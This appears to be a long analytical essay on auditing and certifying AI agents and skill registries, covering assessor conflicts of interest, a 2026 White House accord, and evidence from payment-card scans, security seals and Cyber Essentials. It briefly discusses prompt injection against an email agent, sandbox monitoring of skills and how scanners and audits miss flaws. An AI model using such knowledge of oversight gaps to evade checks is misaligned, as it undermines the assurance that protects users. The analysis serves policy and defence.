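Static findings alone made the reviewers too cautious about calling anything malicious, but they helped once the reviewers also had records of what the agent had done or tried to do. This is evidence that different tools can complement each other when one of them monitors the skill in use, which none of ClawHub's three original scanners does. The test is small, and a sandbox run can miss an attack that is triggered only by a particular date or customer. A sandbox run also takes longer than reading files, so a registry might use it only for disputed skills.

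Known malware should have its own rule. If several antivirus engines identify the same malicious program in the refund skill, ClawHub should block the skill immediately, even if SkillSpector finds nothing wrong with the instructions. If SkillSpector warns that the skill can issue refunds and no other scanner flags it, ClawHub should instead send the skill to a reviewer, who can check whether it explains and limits that ability.

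## Conflicts of interest and how to limit them

Koc and colleagues, who compared ClawHub's scanners, had a stake in the result. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose agent uses ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, the scanner that raised by far the most alarms. They argued that the scanners detect different risks. That explanation suits NVIDIA better than the alternative, that many of SkillSpector's alarms were false.

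A conflict of interest is a reason to prefer one result over another. It doesn't show that anyone distorted the result, and in this case there is some evidence that nobody did. Koc and colleagues described a skill that got SkillSpector's top risk score although ClawHub's own review rated it clean. They also published the counts others need to calculate how much of the disagreement came from SkillSpector's high alarm rate.

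Nearly everyone who tests AI systems has some conflict of interest, so a buyer who rejected all conflicted evidence would have almost none left. It is more useful to ask how a specific conflict could affect a specific result, and whether there is evidence that it did.

### The assessed company pays

The seller of the email agent chooses and pays the firm that assesses it, and can hire a different one next year. A firm that wants to keep the client has a reason to accept a weak excuse, use easy attacks or leave the order database out of the scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

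A seller can get a biased result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose half of all assessors would pass the weaker version of the email agent against the vague control AIS-11. If the seller can quietly drop an assessor that is about to fail the agent and try another, up to three in all, the agent's chance of passing is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The buyer sees one honest report and doesn't learn about any assessors the seller dropped.

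Competition between firms can also discourage thorough audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that careless competitors can undercut auditors who do the work properly. A buyer who sees only a badge can't tell a cheap audit from a thorough one, so the thorough firm has trouble justifying its price.

The best evidence that this conflict biases results comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent teams to measure the same plants again. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the independent teams found that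 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that careless measurement alone would be unlikely to produce.

No published study has measured AI assessors in this way. The gap could be much smaller for them, since a large audit firm has a reputation to lose and its corporate clients may read the report. It could also be larger, because an assessor who was lenient with an AI agent would leave less evidence than one who misreported a chimney reading.

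Product testers have faced more open pressure. NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, planned to publish results for CrowdStrike's Falcon software in February 2017. CrowdStrike had earlier paid NSS for private tests and objected to its methods. CrowdStrike sued to block publication, arguing among other things that NSS had broken the software's licence terms. The court refused to stop NSS, which published a poor rating. In 2018, NSS filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards group, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent testing. The case never went to trial.

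When NSS and CrowdStrike settled their dispute in 2019, NSS retracted the Falcon results and said it had tested the product without properly enabling its prevention features. An outsider can't tell how much of the retraction was an honest correction and how much was a concession to end the lawsuit. The dispute shows that a vendor with a large legal budget can make an unfavourable test expensive for the tester, though the vendor may also be right about the test. AI companies could put similar legal pressure on testers, given that six of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that may discourage outside testing.

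### The tester sells the remedy

A company that sells both a scanner and a filter against prompt injection has a reason to find problems before it sells the filter and to find none afterwards. Suppose it attacks a customer's email agent 1,000 times, and 300 attacks work. The customer installs the filter, and when the company repeats the scan, the success rate drops from 30% to 3%. If the company used the same attacks to develop both products, that drop shows little about how well the filter stops other attacks. Against new attacks, the filter might reduce the rate only to 18%.

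Advice creates a related conflict, because an assessor who helped design a safeguard later has to judge their own work. According to Schellman, AIUC is in this position with AIUC-1 because it helps a company close gaps before testing the company's agent. A separate firm reviews the other evidence, which limits the problem, but if AIUC recommended a filter that doesn't work, its own testers would still have to discover that.

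The best-known case comes from accounting. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading, and Enron collapsed the following year. Nobody can show that Andersen would have been stricter without the consulting fees, but losing Enron as a client would have meant losing those fees as well as the audit contract.

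Some newer companies both prepare customers for audits and carry out the audits. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes a company that sells software for preparing for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits and also owns the accounting firm that carries out audits. Customers get an auditor on the first day and report finishing SOC 2 audits up to 60% faster. Some of that speed could come from collecting the right evidence the first time, and some from an auditor who asks fewer questions, but the 60% figure doesn't show how much comes from each. The accounting firm undergoes peer review, and the profile gives no evidence of a compromised audit, so this case shows only that there is an incentive to audit leniently.

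The American Bazaar reports that in 2026 an anonymous Substack post accused the compliance start-up Delve of "falsely" convincing hundreds of customers that they complied with privacy and security rules. The post said this could expose the customers to criminal liability under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and to fines under the EU's data protection law. Its author, writing as "DeepDelver", claimed to have worked at a former Delve client and to have investigated with others disappointed by the service.

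Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims. According to AIChief's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve denied supplying fake evidence and said it gave customers draft templates, as other compliance platforms do. It also said customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms. DeepDelver told TechCrunch this response was lazy and brazen.

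These accounts don't establish whether the accusation is true. But the arrangement Delve describes in its answer creates a conflict of interest even if every firm in the network is honest, because an auditor that gets much of its work through one platform has a reason not to upset that platform by rejecting its customers' evidence. Templates are harmless if the customer replaces the draft text with a description of what it really does and the auditor then checks that description. If neither happens, the auditor approves a description that the platform wrote.

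### The tester helped write the method

Tarre (2026) reports in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* that Tumeryk's chief executive, Rohit Valia, co-authored the concept paper for RiskRubric's second version and helped develop its scoring method. Tumeryk is now an official scoring provider under that method. Its new assessment service also includes reviews of how a company's staff use AI, analysis of how it governs its agents, and documents to support audits. Tumeryk could therefore give a customer a low score and then sell that customer help with raising it.

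Someone who writes a method and also runs a scanner can favour whatever the scanner already does well. If Tumeryk's scanner were strong on prompt injection and weak on tracing network traffic, its chief executive would have a reason to give prompt injection more weight in the method. Nobody has shown that this happened. The arrangement also has an innocent explanation, since people who build scanners know which indicators a machine can measure. CSA's Daniele Catteddu says in Tarre's article that risk assessment is strongest with "multiple independent perspectives". More scanners would help against a bug in Tumeryk's software, but not against a bias in the method, because every scanner has to follow the same method.

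The same question applies to NSS Labs' work on AI. The company closed in 2020 but was active again by March 2026, when it published a white paper on testing guardrails, the filters and limits around an AI model. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the paper. All three sell AI guardrails. In the paper, NSS Labs argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests, a claim that could help its supporters sell their products.

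The paper recommends testing the detection of hostile inputs, control of data leaving in outputs, and safeguards for agents. F5, AWS and Microsoft sell filters, so they had a reason to favour testing those over asking whether an agent needs so many permissions. But the paper also calls for independent and adversarial testing, which could embarrass its supporters if someone else chose the attacks. It proposes a method and doesn't rank products, so there are no ratings yet that anyone could have skewed. A better test of NSS's independence will be whether it publishes an unflattering result for one of the three companies.

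### The scheme owner earns from certificates or insurance

A scheme owner that charges for each certificate earns more if more companies pass. It can lower a threshold, approve lenient auditors or delay withdrawing a certificate from a good customer. Membership fees have a milder effect. CSA, for example, is partly funded by corporate members, some of which sell the kinds of product that RiskRubric rates. There is no evidence that membership has affected a score.

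The US Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, had promised to recheck each holder every year but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The case shows that a scheme owner neglected work that would have cost it money and might have driven away customers, but it doesn't show that the skipped websites would have failed.

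AIUC's incentives are more complicated because it also sells insurance for AI agents. If it certifies and insures a weak agent, it may have to pay for the damage. This should make it stricter than a scheme owner that earns only fees.

The more certified companies buy the insurance, the stricter AIUC has reason to be. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earned $15,000 by certifying a weak agent, and that the weakness added a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If every certified company bought insurance, each weak agent would add an expected $20,000 a year in claims, more than the fee. If only half did, the average would fall to $10,000, and certifying weak agents would be profitable.

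An insurer can also protect itself without protecting the buyer. It might certify a mediocre agent and then charge the seller a higher premium or exclude the most likely kind of loss from the policy. The buyer of the email agent sees the certificate but not the premium, although the premium may better reflect the insurer's view of the risk. There is no evidence that AIUC has done any of this, but a buyer could still ask whether the seller is insured with AIUC, for how much, and what the policy excludes.

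### What the White House accord asks for

Conflicts like these became a national issue in the United States on 29 September 2026, when six companies signed the voluntary, two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including the risk that they hack other people's systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump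 called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an "auditor or evaluator", what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might spend two months attacking one developer's model, while an auditor might spend a week reading the other developer's own test reports.

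Desai has an interest in this argument, as her article discloses. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may assess. She also praises the planned combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, and Schellman is one of the firms that audit against AIUC-1. Her objection is still easy to verify, since it concerns what the accord leaves out. Wheeler (2026), from the think tank Brookings, similarly argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

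The accord had no dates at first. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. (Stan lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

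This order creates its own conflict of interest, because the deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will use. A company may well ask the auditor to help write them. That would be sensible, but the auditor would then be assessing controls it helped design. Desai warns about this situation. The companies could avoid it by getting the advice from a different firm.

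### Disclosure, separation and accreditation

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the most commonly proposed. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work, and RiskRubric lets a company score its own product if it discloses that it did so. Disclosure helps readers who can act on it, for example by asking for the transcripts or commissioning a second test. It's much less useful to readers who see only a grade, because they can know that Tumeryk's chief executive helped write the method and still not know how many points to subtract.

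Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, perhaps because they felt it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. A company's security team should do better than these volunteers, especially if it can check the evidence, but a small business choosing between two letter grades might not.

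Separating advice from audit stops assessors from marking their own work. After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of companies listed in the US from selling those clients many kinds of consulting. The general standard for firms that certify management systems likewise bars them from consulting for their clients on those systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 builds on that standard for AI. Separation duplicates some work, because the second firm has to learn what the first already knew. The assessed company also still chooses and pays its auditor, so even an auditor with no consulting business may fear losing the client.

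The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent AI evaluation, proposed a stricter version for frontier developers. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), was published 11 days before the accord and has more than 100 signatories. The letter rules out payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. It also says developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside, or do other significant business with them. A large accounting firm that advises a developer on tax could fail this last condition, although the letter doesn't define "significant".

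The signatories have conflicts too, since several run organisations that might be hired. One is Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, who signed in a personal capacity like everyone else. If AIUC insures only agents that pass its tests, part of its income depends on its findings, which is the kind of reward the letter would rule out. AIUC isn't breaking the letter, which covers evaluators embedded in frontier AI companies and not certificates for agents, but the same principle seems to apply.

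Accreditation can remove incompetent assessors and some dishonest ones. It works less well against the pressure to please a client, because the accreditor reviews only a few of the audits the client pays for. Environmental auditors in Gujarat needed the regulator's approval before they could work, and they still missed most violations. Accreditation is even weaker if the accreditor gains from having more assessors, as a scheme owner does.

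### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also tested what would happen if the auditors no longer depended on the plants. They worked with the state regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The other half continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, instead of letting the plant choose one, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams then visited a random sample of plants and repeated about 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the teams' readings.

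Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ), mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. Honest audits reduced pollution presumably because plants expected the regulator to act on true readings.

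The plants in the experiment got random assignment, pooled payment and re-checks together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. A scheme that copied only the easiest part might get most of the benefit or very little of it.

Re-checks probably carry over best to AI, because they don't require changing who pays for assessments. If a scheme owner had a second firm repeat a random 20% of assessments, an assessor who wrongly passed ten agents a year would have an 89% chance of having at least one of those ten re-checked. Even if re-checks missed a fifth of the bad passes they covered, the chance of exposure would still be about 83%. An assessor who wrongly passed only one agent would usually go undetected, so the penalty has to be severe enough to deter.

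Comparing the two results is harder than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the smoke from the same chimney. Suppose the original assessor succeeded in two of 300 attacks on the email agent, and the second firm succeeded in eight of 300. If all attempts were independent and both firms were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in nine. A gap of two against 20 would almost never occur by chance, but the second firm might have invented better attacks. A fair re-check should first repeat the original attacks on the same build and re-judge the saved answers, and only then try new attacks. If a new attack succeeds, the scheme owner shouldn't treat it as proof that the original assessor cheated.

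Assigning assessors at random would stop a seller from trying several until one passes its agent. This suits schemes with many similar products, such as email agents or MCP servers, and enough assessors to draw from. It is less suited to frontier models, because few companies develop them and few firms have the skills to test them. A firm that understands biological weapons may be bad at auditing a data centre's security, so the random draw would have to be from a short list of qualified firms for each task.

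A bigger difference is that environmental audits in Gujarat were compulsory. A plant couldn't opt out if it disliked its assigned auditor, but an AI company could leave a voluntary scheme or switch to one with friendlier rules. Pooled payment has the same weakness, because someone has to make the companies keep paying. A large buyer could apply some pressure by accepting certificates only from schemes that assign the assessor. The six companies in the White House accord could bind themselves by contract, but they haven't said they will.

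### What the developer's money buys

One reasonable defence of the present system is that the developer's money buys expertise and access that nobody else is paying for. Suppose a proper audit of the email agent costs $30,000, and the agent has 300 customers who would each value the result at $500. Together they would gain $150,000, but no single customer would spend $30,000 to gain $500, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. The developer can pay once and show the report to everyone.

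Public money might fill the gap, but at present it fills little of it. DSIT estimates the UK's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 and hopes it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption fall. If commercial customers paid for most of that growth, assessors would depend more on their clients. Skills are also scarce. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Assessors therefore need frequent practice on current models, which they can often get only by working for the developers.

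This is a good argument for letting developers pay, but a weaker one for letting them choose the assessor, set the scope and end the contract when they dislike the findings, because payment can be separated from control. A developer could pay a fixed sum into a fund run by someone else, who would pick the assessor from a short list. If developers won't accept that, a three-year contract that they can't cancel because of an unfavourable finding would remove much of the threat of changing assessor and give the assessor time to learn how the system works. A different firm should probably take over afterwards, since three years is long enough for an assessor to become friendly with a client.

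Developers can fairly object to choosing assessors by lottery, because every additional firm that might see a model's internals adds a security risk. They need some way to refuse a firm, and could be allowed to do so on stated security grounds if an outside body decides whether those grounds are genuine. Without that outside review, a developer could use security as an excuse to reject whichever firm found the most problems last time.

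Assessors can become financially independent of a developer more easily than they can stop relying on it for access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will create meaningful oversight. The same question applies to any developer that sets the terms of its own inspection. An assessor with secure funding can still lose access after reporting something embarrassing. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore calls for access equal to that of the developer's own highly privileged employees, limits on non-disclosure agreements and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. It also calls for evaluators to publish the nature of their access and the terms they worked under. If a developer withdrew access partway through, readers would then at least know that the evaluation was incomplete.

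## Whether scanned and certified systems are more secure

An evaluation may not make a system safer, even if the evaluator is independent and has full access. It improves security only if it finds real flaws, the developer repairs them, and attackers then do less damage. For example, a scanner might find that the email agent can send mail to any address, but the seller might ignore the finding. Or the seller might fix the mail tool, but attackers might still get in through the order database.

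### How to test detection, repair and incidents

Detection is the easiest step to study because researchers can plant flaws in a system, order a scan as an ordinary customer would, and count how many of the flaws the scanner reports.

To study whether flaws get fixed, someone has to record each finding, what the developer did about it, and whether a different tester can still exploit the flaw with new attacks a few months later.

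The effect of certification on incidents is much harder to measure. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones isn't enough, because companies choose whether to apply. The comparison may overstate the benefit if careful companies apply because they expect to pass easily, or understate it if companies with weak security apply because they most need to reassure customers. Researchers could avoid both problems by offering free certification to a random half of a group of companies, then comparing incidents at all the companies that got the offer, including those that turned it down or failed, with incidents at the rest.

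Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 5% of email agents have a serious incident each year, and certification halves that rate. The trial would need about 900 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six companies are reported to hold an AIUC-1 certificate. If each ran one agent with a 5% yearly risk, and certification had no effect, there would still be a 74% chance of a year without incidents. Such a year would therefore be almost no evidence that certification works, and a single breach wouldn't show that it had failed.

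The tests of skill scanners and judges described so far measured detection. They didn't track what developers repaired or count later attacks. Fin, a certified vendor, says that companies fix weaknesses before they get their AIUC-1 report, but its statement doesn't include a count of flaws before and after. Older studies of ordinary websites and companies provide more evidence about repair and incidents.

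### A flawed shop that six scanners certified

The big card brands require every business that handles card payments to follow a common security standard. Most online shops only have to fill in a questionnaire and pass an outside scan every three months. An on-site audit is for businesses with at least a million card transactions a year. The PCI Security Standards Council, which owns the scheme, approves the scanning companies.

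Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the PCI Security Standards Council. After each scan they fixed only what the company required, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

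All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found seven. None detected that the shop sent login details without encryption or found the two places where an attacker could use SQL injection. Two of the approved companies used the same scanning engine, so the six produced only five sets of results. One of those two charged $2,995 a year and the other $495.

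Some companies found flaws but let them pass. All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The Council's guidelines call for an automatic failure in that case, but only two companies required a fix. The engine that two companies shared found 17 flaws, but the researchers had to fix only ten of them. A scheme owner that tested only whether scanners detect flaws would miss this problem.

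The best scanner also wrongly flagged a harmless currency-switching feature as an SQL injection flaw, and the researchers had to change working code to get the certificate.

In May 2019, Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live shops for 17 flaws that they could test for without disturbing the sites. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have blocked certification. Much of that total comes from the 63% of shops that lacked a required integrity check on scripts loaded from other sites. The researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but didn't confirm this. They also didn't compare the shops with uncertified ones, so the 86% can't show whether certification helps.

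Putting the two halves of the study together gives a hint, though.

| Flaw | Scanning companies that found it | Companies that required a fix | Live shops with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors can browse the server's folders | 6 of 6 | 6 | 0% |
| A risky diagnostic command is switched on | 6 of 6 | 6 | 4% |
| The remote-login software is out of date | 4 of 6 | 4 | 9% |
| The database is open to the internet | 6 of 6 | 2 | 5% |
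| Sensitive data travels unencrypted | 0 of 6 | 0 | 14% |
| The server reveals details of its software | 6 of 6 | 1 | 21% |
| Outside scripts have no integrity check | 1 of 6 | 1 | 63% |

The flaws that every scanning company made the researchers fix were rare on live shopping sites, and most of those that the companies missed or tolerated were more common. This pattern would fit scans removing the flaws they enforce and leaving the rest. But the rare flaws may be rare even without scans because web software comes with safe settings for them. The comparison also covers only seven flaws, and the live sites may have used other scanning companies.

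Shops have to answer the questionnaire themselves. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version.

In 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, which was considered compliant with the payment card security standard at the time. We can't tell from one breach how many others the standard prevented, though people often cite cases like this as evidence against certification.

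### Sites with a security seal and sites without one

A security seal is an image that a website displays to show that a security company scans it regularly. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) found 8,302 websites with seals from ten providers. The researchers could pair 2,238 of these, each with a site that had no seal but was in the same category and within ten places of it in a popularity ranking.

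They then looked for nine visible signs of good or bad security practice, and overall the sites with seals didn't look any more careful than those without. Only three signs differed significantly. Sites with seals more often protected their cookies from scripts (42% against 30%), but less often protected forms against forged requests (6% against 12%) or stopped other sites from displaying their pages inside a frame (3.7% against 5.1%).

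Pairing sites this way removes differences in popularity and type of business, but not in how secure the sites were before they bought the seal. If weak sites bought seals and then improved to average, the result would look the same. The signs are also indirect, since a site can follow all these practices and still have a serious vulnerability.

So the researchers looked for holes by hand. They asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. With one working day per site, they found severe flaws in seven of the nine. In six, the flaws included some that were easy to discover and that the seal provider had missed. The 95% interval for seven out of nine runs from about 40% to 97%, and sites that volunteer may not be typical. Nobody attacked sites without seals for comparison, so this test shows that a seal is no guarantee, but not that it makes no difference. (One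 shop with a seal returned a database error to the researchers' request for permission, because the message contained the word "don't". An apostrophe that breaks a database command is a classic sign of SQL injection.)

Five years before the payment-card study, Van Goethem and colleagues also built a shop with planted flaws and got similar results. Two of the eight providers they tested found none of the flaws, and the best found five of the 11 that applied to it.

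Most providers hide a site's seal if the owner doesn't fix a flaw within a few days. The study tracked seals for two months, and 333 sites, or 4% of the total, lost their seal or got it back at least once. A seal that returned probably means that the owner repaired something, though some owners may just have renewed their subscription late. So the seals did prompt some repairs, but perhaps not many. Hiding a seal also helps attackers choose targets, because they can see which sites have lost theirs.

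### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong sites

Adverse selection in certification means that the companies that least deserve a certificate are the most eager to get one. The best-known example is TRUSTe, a privacy-seal company that later settled with the Federal Trade Commission over skipped rechecks.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites certified by TRUSTe with other popular websites, about half a million in all. It identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites for spam, spyware and scams. By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

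For a seal to be a good sign, trustworthy sites have to hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe had certified 874 of the 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) and 50 of the 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38%). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

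TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right if, for example, 8% of the sites that applied were untrustworthy and TRUSTe's changes brought this down to 5.4%. Certification would have improved those sites, but the certified group would still have been worse than average. Edelman's data can't separate the effect of certification from differences in which sites applied, because he didn't observe the sites before they applied.

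Edelman's measure also differs from what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but SiteAdvisor would mark it down. Visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good behaviour, though, so I think the comparison is fair from their point of view, if not entirely fair to TRUSTe. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

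A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy. Three sites are too few to show whether strict entry rules solve the problem. The difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine sites were estimated to be more likely than uncertified ones to be untrustworthy.

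TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy as it grew. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour, so this comparison assumes that sites don't change much. He suggests that the first members' good reputation made the seal attractive to less trustworthy sites. The same could happen with an AI certificate if its first holders are well-known companies and it later becomes easy to get.

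### The insurance claims behind Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme with five basic technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, malware protection and prompt software updates. For the ordinary certificate, a company assesses itself and an outside assessor reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests.

DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) reports that organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W of the National Cyber Security Centre gives a later figure of 92%, from the provider of the insurance that comes free with certification. These figures reflect actual losses, unlike those in the website studies.

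They could still reflect who applies. Suppose that certification does nothing, that careful organisations have a 0.4% chance of making a claim each year, and that careless ones have a 4% chance. If 95% of certified organisations and 30% of the others are careful, the claim rates are

certified: 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.58%

uncertified: 0.30 × 0.4% + 0.70 × 4% = 2.92%

In this example, the certified group makes 80% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect, but the example needs extreme differences to produce that gap. For carelessness alone to explain it, careless organisations must be at least five times as common in the uncertified group as in the certified one, and at least five times as likely as careful organisations to make a claim. That is possible, but a mixture of selection and real protection seems more plausible.

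The gap could also come from the insurance itself. If certified organisations got their policy free and the others paid for theirs, the others may include more organisations that expected to need it. A company with free cover of £25,000 may also have a larger policy elsewhere and claim on that instead. Anne W's article doesn't give the number of claims or explain how similar the two groups were, so her conclusion that the 92% figure "underscores the scheme's effectiveness" is too strong.

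There is evidence of selection in both directions. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer in one of DSIT's case studies, found when it assessed itself that it already met around 90% of the requirements. A company like this would probably have made few claims anyway. But the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which is based on repeated interviews with the same organisations, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the five controls afterwards. ISMS.online reports from the same survey that they were also more likely to gain a certificate. Some organisations have little choice, since 35% of those DSIT surveyed said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it.

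Before-and-after comparisons are also misleading if organisations improve their security after a bad year, because a better year often follows a bad one anyway. In the longitudinal survey, 34% of organisations that had suffered a harmful incident reported only a harmless one at the next interview. According to the survey, this could mean better resilience or just a milder attack.

One case largely avoids the problem that careful businesses may be more likely to seek certification. The NCSC describes a wealth management company that asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and saw incidents fall by around 80%. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* names the company as St James's Place. IASME runs the scheme for the NCSC, so both have an interest in its success. Neither account mentions a comparison group, so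 other changes in those years, such as staff training or new email filters, could account for some of the drop.

DSIT's evaluation can't fill this gap. It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified, but didn't closely match the two groups. It didn't try to count attacks, because they are infrequent and companies may not report them. When asked whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, only 8% of certificate holders said they had noticed a reduction, 35% said they hadn't, and 57% found it too hard to say. Confidence is a poor substitute for incident data, because 82% of certificate holders trusted the controls to protect them, but organisations without the certificate were about as confident in their own security.

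The evidence for the controls is stronger than the evidence for the certificate. DSIT cites a 2015 analysis of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could reach over the internet, which found that the five controls would mitigate 99% of them. That result applies when a company has the controls in place, but it doesn't show how many certified companies keep them in place for the rest of the year.

A lottery for places on a certification programme would be feasible. IASME reports that a funded programme put 311 small and vulnerable organisations through Cyber Essentials Plus for free. If a programme of that size picked organisations at random from a longer list, researchers could later test both those picked and those not picked for serious flaws. Flaws are far more common than incidents, so the groups could be smaller than in a study that counted incidents. About 240 organisations in each group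 would be enough to detect a drop from 86% with a serious flaw to 76%.

### What carries over to AI systems

AI companies also decide whether to apply for certification, so the incentives are almost the same as they were for privacy seals. There is no obvious reason why adverse selection should be weaker for AI agents, and it could be stronger because buyers find it harder to judge an agent for themselves.

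The email agent can also have ordinary security faults, because it runs on servers with passwords, databases and software that needs updating. Basic controls should protect these about as well as they protect an online shop.

A shop can fix an exposed database by closing it to the internet, and a second scan can confirm that the flaw is gone. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, so a clean retest is weaker evidence. An agent may also have a new model or tool by the following month, whereas a closed database stays closed until someone opens it. Attackers can adapt to a public scanner, so its results may become less informative as it becomes better known.

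Incidents involving AI agents are also harder to count than card theft. Stolen card numbers tend to turn up in fraud reports, but an email sent by a hijacked agent can look like any other email. Companies with better logs will notice more of these emails. If certification improves a company's logs, certified companies may report more incidents than uncertified ones even if they suffer fewer. A study would have to look for incidents the same way in both groups, for example by sending every agent the same harmless test attack.

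Skill registries could probably produce good evidence soonest because they handle so many items. ClawHub gets about 350 new listings a day. If it applied an extra check to a random half of them, and about 0.3% were malicious, each half would contain around 50 malicious skills after 100 days. ClawHub could then compare how many users installed malicious skills from each half before the skills were caught. For agents, an insurer with enough policies could compare claims for certified and uncertified agents, if it covered both. A more ambitious study could copy the Gujarat experiment, which measured pollution as well as the audits.

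### The case for checking anyway

The best argument for these checks is that common faults cause a lot of harm, and even mediocre scanners find some of them for very little money. This argument doesn't depend on the 80% figure. One of the approved scanners in the payment-card study cost $250 a year. It found 16 of the 29 flaws, and the researchers had to fix 13 before the shop passed. The shop was still insecure, but an attacker would have had fewer ways in.

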